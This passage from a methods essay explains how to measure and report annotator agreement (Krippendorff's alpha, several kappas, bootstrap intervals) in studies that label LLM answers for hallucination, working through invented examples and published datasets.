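Suppose annotator C had skipped answer 10. That answer would then have two labels, Entailed and Tangential, and its two ordered pairs would each count as 1. With 29 labels in total, D_o would be 4/29 and alpha would rise from 0.63 to 0.67. If B had also skipped it, the answer would drop out of the calculation, and alpha for the other nine answers would be 0.81.

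Annotators probably skip difficult answers more often than easy ones, which would make alpha too high. Alpha is reliable with missing labels only if the missing labels are unrelated to the difficulty of the answers. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested that case by deleting labels at random from simulated data. With half of the labels missing, alpha was off by less than 1% on average in all three scenarios.

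### Ordered labels

If researchers treat the labels as ordered, the distance δ² supplies the weight for each disagreement. Krippendorff's ordinal distance depends on how often annotators used the labels. Add up the number of times they used the two labels and any labels between them, subtract half of the total for the two labels themselves, and square the result. For Tangential and Entailed, this gives (29 − 14.5)², or 210.25. For Query-Inconsistent and Entailed, it gives (30 − 11)², or 361. The table divides each distance by the largest one, which doesn't affect alpha, and compares the results with squared steps between labels:

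| | Nominal | Krippendorff's ordinal | Squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential and Entailed | 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Query-Inconsistent and Tangential | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Query-Inconsistent and Entailed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha for the ten answers | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The ordinal distance between Query-Inconsistent and Tangential is very small because annotators rarely used either label. Disagreements between these two labels would therefore hardly affect alpha, even though the boundary between them determines the 2023 scheme's hallucination rate.

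Squaring the number of steps between labels lowers alpha here because one annotator called answer 10 Entailed and another called it Query-Inconsistent. Those labels are two steps apart, so the mismatch counts four times as much as one between neighbouring labels.

The choice of distance can matter far more on longer scales. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists examine 50 breast cancer samples and rate how fast the tumour cells were multiplying on a ten-level scale. Observed agreement was only 10% and nominal alpha was 0.20, but ordinal alpha was 0.81 because the pathologists usually chose levels close together. In a similar example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people used a four-level scale to rate how likely each newspaper article made an election challenger's victory seem. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76.

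Researchers should therefore report which distance they used and choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they could try several and publish the highest alpha.

### What other coefficients count as chance

Several other coefficients also correct for chance. For nominal labels they share one form, where P_o is the observed agreement and P_c is the agreement expected by chance:

(P_o − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

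Alpha fits this form as well, with P_c equal to 1 − D_e. The coefficients differ in what they assume about annotators who label at random:

| Coefficient | Assumed random labelling | P_c | Value for the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randolph's kappa | Uses all available labels equally often | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Uses labels in the proportions of all annotators combined | 0.562 | 0.62 |
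| Krippendorff's alpha | Draws two of the 30 labels, without putting the first one back | 0.547 | 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa, A and B | Keeps each annotator's own proportions | 0.620 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa, A and C | Keeps each annotator's own proportions | 0.540 | 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa, B and C | Keeps each annotator's own proportions | 0.510 | 0.59 |

The first three rows use the same observed agreement of 83%. Cohen's kappa compares two people at a time, so its observed agreement is 90% for A and B and 80% for each of the other two pairs.

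Randolph's kappa gives the highest of the three overall values because it expects the least agreement by chance. It also depends on labels that nobody uses. Adding a fourth label for refusals would raise Randolph's kappa from 0.75 to 0.78 even if every annotation stayed the same. Hayes and Krippendorff make this objection to S, an older coefficient for two annotators that defines chance in the same way. The agreement figures from CQA-Eval are Randolph's kappas, so they can't be compared directly with the alphas in the 2023 medical study.

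Fleiss' kappa and alpha differ only in how they calculate chance agreement, the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels match. Kappa assumes that the first label is put back before the second is drawn, while alpha assumes that it is left out. With 30 labels, this changes the result by about 0.01. Zapf and colleagues ran simulations with at least 50 items each and found the two practically identical.

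A less obvious drawback of Cohen's kappa is that it can be higher when one annotator is consistently more lenient than the other. Suppose two annotators disagree about 20 of 100 answers and agree on the other 80, labelling 40 Entailed and 40 Tangential. If each annotator is more lenient in 10 of the disagreements, kappa is 0.60. If the same annotator is more lenient in all 20, kappa rises to 0.62, because the expected agreement falls when the two people use the labels in different proportions. Alpha is 0.60 in both cases. The difference is small, but Hayes and Krippendorff consider a consistent bias evidence that the labelling is unreliable.

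The type of data often settles which coefficient to use:

- Cohen's kappa suits two people who have both labelled every item. The basic version is for nominal labels, and weighted versions exist for ordered ones.
- Fleiss' kappa suits two or more annotators and nominal labels, provided that every item has the same number of labels. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review, it assumes that the annotators are a random selection from a larger group.
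- Randolph's kappa has the same data requirements as Fleiss' kappa. It makes most sense when the list of labels is fixed and nobody has told annotators how often to use each one.
- Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales.

Fleiss' kappa can't use items with missing labels, so researchers have to delete them. When Zapf and colleagues removed half of the labels at random, deleting the incomplete items made the average estimate wrong by 24–26%.

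Eshuijs and colleagues chose alpha over Fleiss' kappa because each annotator had rated only some of the questions. Fleiss' kappa also allows different people to rate different items, as long as each item has the same number of raters. Alpha was still the better choice because some of the ratings were ordered.

### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often treat an alpha of at least 0.8 as good, values from 0.667 to 0.8 as tolerable and anything lower as suspect. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the figure of 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff observed that the correlations analysts in that field looked for, between two hand-coded variables, "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. In 1996, Carletta applied the rule of thumb to kappa in computational linguistics, assuming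 the coefficients were similar enough.

The 1980 comment was thus about how much random error a particular kind of analysis could tolerate. Krippendorff also warned that the disagreements had to be random, since a pattern in them could produce a false correlation. Reidsma and Carletta simulated machine learning and found that if annotators overused one label, their labels could make a program seem more accurate than it was, even when kappa exceeded 0.8.

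Krippendorff's later advice still includes both thresholds. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the makers of a program for analysing texts and interviews, the 2019 edition of his textbook advises researchers to aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667 and in most cases require at least 0.8. They should be stricter if a wrong conclusion could endanger someone's life, which may well apply to medical answers. Researchers use the thresholds to decide whether data are good enough for a particular use. Hayes and Krippendorff explain that agreement better than chance isn't enough, because data can easily pass that test and still contain too much error.

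An alpha of 0.8 means that annotators disagreed one fifth as often as they would have by chance. The guide also says it means that 80% of the data "is coded to a degree better than chance", which is misleading because alpha doesn't divide the items into good and bad ones.

Ji and colleagues describe both of their alphas as high, but by these standards their sentence-level alpha, just above 0.7, is only tolerable. They cite Krippendorff's 2011 text, which gives no thresholds.

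The ten invented answers have an alpha of 0.63, which is below the lower threshold. If annotator C had skipped answer 10, alpha would have been two thirds, almost exactly on the threshold. Researchers need to know how precise their alpha is when one missing label can change it this much.

### Bootstrap intervals

Alpha depends on which answers happen to be in the sample. No formula for its sampling distribution is known, so researchers estimate the uncertainty by resampling their own data, a method called the bootstrap. For the ten answers, it works like this:

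1. Draw ten answers at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keep all three labels for each one.
2. Calculate alpha for the new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and put the results in order.
4. Leave out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining values is a 95% interval.

The interval for the ten answers runs from 0.00 to 1.00. About one new set in ten contains neither of the split answers, which makes alpha 1. Another one in ten contains neither of the unanimously tangential answers, and alpha is then below 0.25 or can't be calculated. With 100 answers in the same proportions, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 0.75, which still includes the lower threshold.

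The ATLAS.ti guide estimates that two annotators using four equally common labels need to label 139 items to show with 95% confidence that alpha is at least 0.8, and 81 items to show that it is at least 0.667. Both numbers are higher if some labels are rare.

Krippendorff's own bootstrap draws individual pairs of labels rather than whole items and keeps D_e fixed. This tends to make the interval too narrow. Pairs from the same item are not independent, because an ambiguous answer is likely to produce several mismatches. When Zapf and colleagues tested a 2015 version on simulated sets of 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. When they resampled whole items, the figure was close to 95%.

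*Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (Krippendorff, 2016) announced a new version two months after that study appeared, because the old one had produced odd results when data were very sparse. The 60% figure therefore doesn't apply to the new version. But it still draws pairs and keeps D_e fixed, so the same objection applies.

The earlier results also need some caution. Hayes and Krippendorff used the method for their 40 newspaper articles and got an interval from 0.71 to 0.81, which is surprisingly narrow for so few articles. Zapf and colleagues resampled whole items for one of their yes-or-no ratings of 50 cancer samples and got a wider interval, from 0.51 to 0.80, although their data are different.

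When annotators label sentences, researchers should resample whole answers, keeping all the sentences and labels in each one. Labels within an answer are not independent, because an annotator who misreads the reference may mislabel several sentences.

As an extreme case, suppose researchers copy each of 100 labelled sentences five times and treat the copies as 500 separate sentences. Alpha hardly changes, but resampling the copies one by one makes its confidence interval less than half as wide, even though nobody has labelled anything new. Resampling real sentences from the same answer one by one also makes the interval too narrow, but by less, because the sentences are not copies of each other.

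The same reasoning applies to answers that share a question. If two models answer the same 50 questions and researchers calculate one alpha for all 100 answers, they should draw questions at random and keep both answers to each one drawn.

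## What an agreement figure does and does not show

A high alpha suggests that similar people following the same instructions on similar items would probably assign much the same labels. This may not hold if the people, instructions or items change. The alpha of 0.72 for factual claims, for example, came from three colleagues who had practised together, and strangers might agree less. Agreement about Vicuna's answers in 2023 is also weak evidence that people would agree about the answers of current models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

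Researchers often take the figure to show more than this. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found several accounts of reliability in research on language. According to one coding manual, kappa assesses "labelling accuracy". Other authors connect reliability with the objectivity of the decisions, or with how well researchers understand the judgements. Accuracy is the hardest of these readings to defend, because neither kappa nor alpha compares labels with the truth.

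### Agreement without accuracy

Labelling is reliable if other annotators could reproduce it, and valid if the labels measure what the researchers want to measure. Labelling has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because annotators can all give the same wrong label.

Ji and colleagues had three annotators judge each medical answer "to rule out potential bias". A majority can overrule one annotator's idiosyncrasies, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make. Suppose all three mistook GATA3 for c-Kit in the answer about uveal melanoma. They would all choose Entailed, which would count as perfect agreement when alpha is calculated. A faulty reference or a bad rule has the same effect. Careful annotators given an outdated library notice will all accept a false sentence about Sundays, and annotators who follow a rule that treats every "may" as speculation will all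 make the same errors.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how often annotators agree on a wrong label. They trained 18 people to label TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers with reference passages of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual labels were correct about 77% of the time. When two people agreed, their label was correct 89% of the time, so about one agreed label in nine was wrong. If the errors had been independent, agreed labels would have been correct at least 92% of the time, which suggests that some passages led several people to the same mistake.

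Two datasets can also both have high annotator agreement but define hallucination differently. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. It used two datasets, *HalluScore* and HalluTruthQA, and Cohen's kappa between annotators was above 0.9 in both for the basic choice between hallucinated and not hallucinated. In *HalluScore*, a wrong answer that admits doubt is an error but not a hallucination. Under the HalluTruthQA guidelines, any answer with at least one incorrect or unsupported claim is a hallucination, with no exception for doubt. If the right year is 1945, the answer "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1950" could therefore get opposite labels in the two datasets. The kappas show that annotators applied each rule consistently, but not which rule is better.

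### When almost every answer gets the same label

Suppose three annotators label 50 answers, and their 150 judgements consist of 140 Entailed, nine Tangential and one Query-Inconsistent. These are close to the shares for Vicuna's direct answers. The table shows the effect of answers on which one annotator differs from the other two:

| Split answers | Matching pairs | Alpha | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
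| 1 of 50 | 98.7% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 of 50 | 97.3% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 4 of 50 | 94.7% | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Alpha falls quickly because two labels drawn at random from this set would differ only 12.6% of the time, and each split answer produces about a tenth as much disagreement. If the annotators had used Entailed and Tangential 75 times each, random labels would differ about half the time, and four split answers would give an alpha of 0.89. Randolph's kappa hardly changes because it does not depend on how often the annotators used each label.

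Ji and colleagues' alpha of more than 0.8 for the answer labels could cover any of several sets of answers, and the choice matters. The table uses the counts reconstructed from their percentages, treats the labels as nominal and assumes that every disagreement was two against one:

| Answers in the calculation | Most split answers possible with alpha above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Vicuna, direct | 1 of 50 |
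| Vicuna, rewritten | 0 of 50 |
| Vicuna, both sets | 2 of 100 |
| ChatGPT, direct | 4 of 50 |
| All four sets | 11 of 200 |

In all of these groupings, the annotators split on at most 8% of the answers, so they agreed closely. But the evidence that they could recognise a tangential answer comes from very few cases. Vicuna's rewritten answers received only three Tangential judgements. Alpha for that set is 1.00 if all three fell on the same answer, 0.32 if they fell on two answers, and −0.01 if they fell on three.

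A pooled alpha can be high even when annotators did not apply a rare label reliably. In the example with one split answer, the annotators unanimously labelled 46 answers Entailed and three Tangential. On the remaining answer, two chose Entailed and one chose Query-Inconsistent. Alpha for all the labels is 0.89, but alpha for Query-Inconsistent against all other labels combined is exactly 0. Query-Inconsistent is the only answer label that the 2023 team counted as hallucination.

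Researchers have long disagreed about whether such low values are fair. Critics of alpha can point out that the annotators in the example with four split answers matched on almost 95% of pairs. The same annotators, working just as carefully, would get a higher alpha if the model had written more tangential answers. On this view, alpha depends partly on the model's answers when it should depend only on the annotators.

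Defenders of alpha reply that a set of 50 answers with hardly any tangential ones is a poor test of whether people can recognise one. Someone who clicked Entailed every time without reading would match a careful colleague on about 93% of the answers. For the same reason, Krippendorff sets alpha to 0 when all the labels are identical.

The defenders have the better argument if the purpose is to identify tangential answers. Suppose that in the example with four split answers, two answers are unanimously Tangential and three others have one Tangential vote each. When one annotator has called an answer Tangential, a second agrees only 67% of the time, compared with 97% for Entailed. The critics have a point when a study only needs to estimate how many answers are direct. That share is 88% if the vote must be unanimous and 96% if a majority is enough, a range many studies could accept.

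Collecting more of the rare cases is a better solution than changing the coefficient. The TRIVIA+ team chose questions for which a large model's answer shared few words with the correct one, and about 35% of the answers in the finished dataset were unfaithful to their passages. This method could miss subtle errors in answers that closely resemble the correct one. Because the questions were selected this way, the dataset also can't show how often models make errors in ordinary use.

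### An alpha near zero and a kappa near one

Eshuijs and colleagues obtained some of the lowest agreement figures in this kind of work and attribute them largely to skew. For each of 130 questions, three people saw three chatbot responses and picked the most and least manipulative. Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 on the four measures that came from a single choice. It was 0.20 for the full ranking of the three responses, which is low but clearly above chance.

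Skew does not convincingly explain the low alpha. Annotators compared an ordinary response with one that the chatbot had been told to make manipulative, and in 72% of ratings they considered the second one worse, which is a mild imbalance. With that imbalance, two annotators who agreed 84% of the time would have an alpha of 0.60. These annotators agreed only 59% of the time, no more than expected by chance.

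The researchers also mention ambiguity as a cause, and their main result doesn't depend on agreement about each question. In the nine clearest categories of manipulation, the instructed response was rated more manipulative 92% of the time. If raters had picked it at random 77% of the time, its actual share of ratings in those categories, a majority would still have chosen it on about 87% of questions. So most raters can choose the instructed response on most questions even when alpha is near zero. Labels like these can show that one group of responses seems more manipulative overall, but not which individual responses are manipulative.

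At the other extreme, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers for *HalluScore*, 827 from each of 17 models. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models. If half of a model's answers were hallucinated, a kappa in this range would mean that the annotators disagreed on between 10 and 25 of its 827 answers.

The two studies differed in almost every respect, and TRIVIA+ is a useful third case:

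| | Manipulation study | *HalluScore* | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators decided | Which response is the most and least manipulative | Whether the answer is hallucinated | Whether the passage supports each sentence |
| What they had to go by | Short descriptions of 13 kinds of manipulation | A verified answer and evidence | A passage, sometimes very long |
| Annotators per item | 3 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
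| Agreement | Alpha from −0.03 to 0.04 on single choices | Cohen's kappa from 0.94 to 0.98 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 |

Differences between the coefficients can't explain gaps this wide. The most likely reason is that some tasks left more to the annotator's judgment than others. *HalluScore* includes a question about when Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. One model's reply, "In 1945", was labeled hallucinated because it leaves the wrong university uncorrected. An annotator with the verified answer has to check more than the year, but doesn't need to know anything about Qabbani. Nobody can write a comparable answer key for manipulation, since a response can be accurate and still manipulative.

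A reference doesn't guarantee high agreement, as TRIVIA+ shows. Its annotators had one too, but they had to find the relevant part of a long text and interpret it. The number of labels also affects agreement. In HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type.

Alansari and colleagues don't specify whether the two *HalluScore* annotators worked independently or whether the kappas predate any discussion between them. When annotators check every answer against the same key, a mistake in the key leads both to the same wrong label without lowering kappa.

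### Careless labels, unclear instructions and real ambiguity

Researchers need to know what caused low agreement before they can fix it. Some annotators read too quickly. In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer includes the claim that the US water polo team scored on three of its five shots with an extra player. The passage breaks off after "scoring on 3", so the correct label is Not Mentioned. An annotator who skims will see the 3 and may well choose Supported.

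Other disagreements come from a gap in the instructions. The 2023 scheme has no rule for partial answers, so two careful people could give different labels to the statin answer that contains only the 16% figure. Some disagreements would remain under any reasonable rule. Clinicians might never agree on whether a patient needs to hear that the side effects of formoterol are "generally not clinically significant", because patients differ in what they want to know.

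Asking the same person again and asking more people can help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause | The same person labels the item again | More people label the item | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The label often changes | A clear majority usually emerges | Better screening or more votes |
| Unclear instructions | The label usually stays the same | People divide according to how they read the instructions | A more specific rule |
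| Real ambiguity | The label may or may not change | The division remains, even with a more specific rule | Publishing how the votes divided |

These are only tendencies. A careless annotator can make the same mistake twice, and an annotator who remembers an item may repeat the old label without reconsidering it.

Disagreement of the last kind also occurs in textual inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), cited by Eshuijs and colleagues, found that disagreements often persisted when more people rated the same sentences and when the raters got more context. Checking a sentence against a reference is a similar task, so some disagreement about support is probably unavoidable. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* attributes low agreement to the guidelines, which is a reasonable first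 explanation but can't be right in every case.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that agreement between annotators partly indicates how subjective a task is, but reveals little about its difficulty, its ambiguity or how attentive the annotators were. It proposes also measuring how consistently each annotator labels the same item at different times. In CQA-Eval, for example, physicians repeated their own relevance ratings for sentences only 64% of the time, so much of the disagreement between them may have come from individual uncertainty rather than firm differences of opinion.

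Combined labels can be good even when agreement between individual annotators is low. If three people are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time. The final TRIVIA+ labels are probably better than you would expect from a kappa of 0.46, though errors shared by annotators will have reduced the benefit of voting.

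### Random errors and patterned errors

Alpha depends on how many disagreements there are and which labels they involve, but not on what the disputed answers have in common. If two annotators disagree about ten of 100 answers, those ten might be a random mixture, or they might all be refusals that one annotator calls Tangential and the other calls Query-Inconsistent. Alpha is the same in both cases if the label counts are the same.

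The difference matters when researchers use one annotator's labels to train or test a program. The program can learn very little from random errors, but it can learn that annotator's habit from the refusals and will then score well on any test labeled by the same person. Reidsma and Carletta warned of this effect but also concluded that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels as long as the disagreement looks like random noise.

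Chen and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels on TRIVIA+. They took several programs that detect hallucinations and scored them against the human-verified labels, then against worse ones. In one version, they flipped 15% of the verified labels at random. In another, they used labels from a machine judge, which matched the verified labels 74.9% of the time. The table gives F1 scores:

| Detector | Verified labels | Random flips | Machine-made labels |
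|---|---|---|---|
| Machine judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
| Machine judge with optimised instructions | 0.670 | 0.607 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| Model trained on verified labels | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between an answer and other generated answers. The version in the table used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Random flips lowered every score, but the machine-made labels raised them all despite containing more errors. The scores of the two machine judges rose by far the most. Their instructions were variations on those of the judge that had produced the labels, so the test mostly measured how closely the two judges resembled that one.

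Against verified labels, SelfCheckGPT was slightly more accurate than the judge with three examples, at 75.7% compared with 73.8%. Against machine-made labels, the judge scored 93.0% and SelfCheckGPT 74.7%. A researcher with only the machine-made labels would have chosen the less accurate detector and overestimated its accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

Patterned errors in the labels inflate a detector's score when the detector makes the same errors. The team also replaced verified labels with those of annotators who had disagreed with them. These errors presumably had patterns too, because people make more mistakes on difficult sentences, but the F1 score of the judge with three examples fell to 0.682 or 0.636, depending on how the team chose the replacements.

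TRIVIA+ supports Reidsma and Carletta's warning about misleading test scores, but it doesn't show that patterned errors, which are linked to particular answers, are worse for training than random ones. Training a model on each kind of faulty label lowered its F1 score on verified labels from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, with no significant difference between random and patterned errors. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that patterned errors do significant harm, in contrast to random ones.

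### Missing figures and what to publish

Published agreement figures may be higher than is typical, because researchers can leave out low ones. Of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 27 reported no agreement figure, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low.

The team suspects that some researchers left out poor agreement figures, perhaps because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. The survey can't confirm this, and some researchers may never have calculated agreement. In eight of the 27 cases, there was only one annotator or the paper didn't say how many there were, so agreement may have been impossible to measure. The other 19 could have reported a figure. The true share of low results would be 4% if none of those 19 had low agreement and 38% (21 out of 56) if all of them did.

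Measuring agreement takes time, and the survey team did not measure its own because the work was too slow. One author read each paper, and two authors later rechecked all the entries. Schmidtová and colleagues ask reviewers not to reject a study for low agreement if the researchers took proper precautions and discuss the result.

A study helps readers most by publishing every annotator's label for every item. Only 20 of the surveyed papers released any annotation data. With the raw labels from the 2023 medical study, readers could see which answers the reported alphas covered and whether the Tangential votes were concentrated on a few answers or spread across many. Each label needs an anonymous annotator code, an answer code and a question code. Readers can then check whether any annotator overuses a label and calculate an interval that accounts for related items.

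The paper itself should report agreement for each label. For the invented example with four split answers, a short table is enough:

| Label | Judgements | Answers with at least one vote | Unanimous answers | Alpha against all other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 140 | 48 | 44 | 0.57 |
| Tangential | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Query-Inconsistent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The overall alpha of 0.58 also needs an interval. Resampling the 50 answers gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.92. The interval is this wide because about 13% of the resampled sets contain neither of the two answers that every annotator labelled tangential, and in those sets alpha is 0 or lower. Without the interval, a reader could not tell that the data are compatible with almost any level of agreement.

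Studies should report raw percentage agreement alongside the chance-corrected figure, because the two together reveal skew in the labels. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports both when comparing GPT-4o's labels with those of a human expert. Studies should also report what the annotators could see. In *CrossHallu*, the expert saw the question, the reference answer and the response, but not GPT-4o's label. Readers also need the full instructions with examples, which only six of the surveyed evaluations provided, and they need to know whether agreement was measured before or after the annotators discussed their labels. A study of several models should give separate agreement figures for each.

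None of these figures can reveal an error that all the annotators made, so someone with better sources should also check a random sample of the unanimous labels. If that person checks 50 and finds no mistakes, the researchers can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the unanimous labels are wrong.
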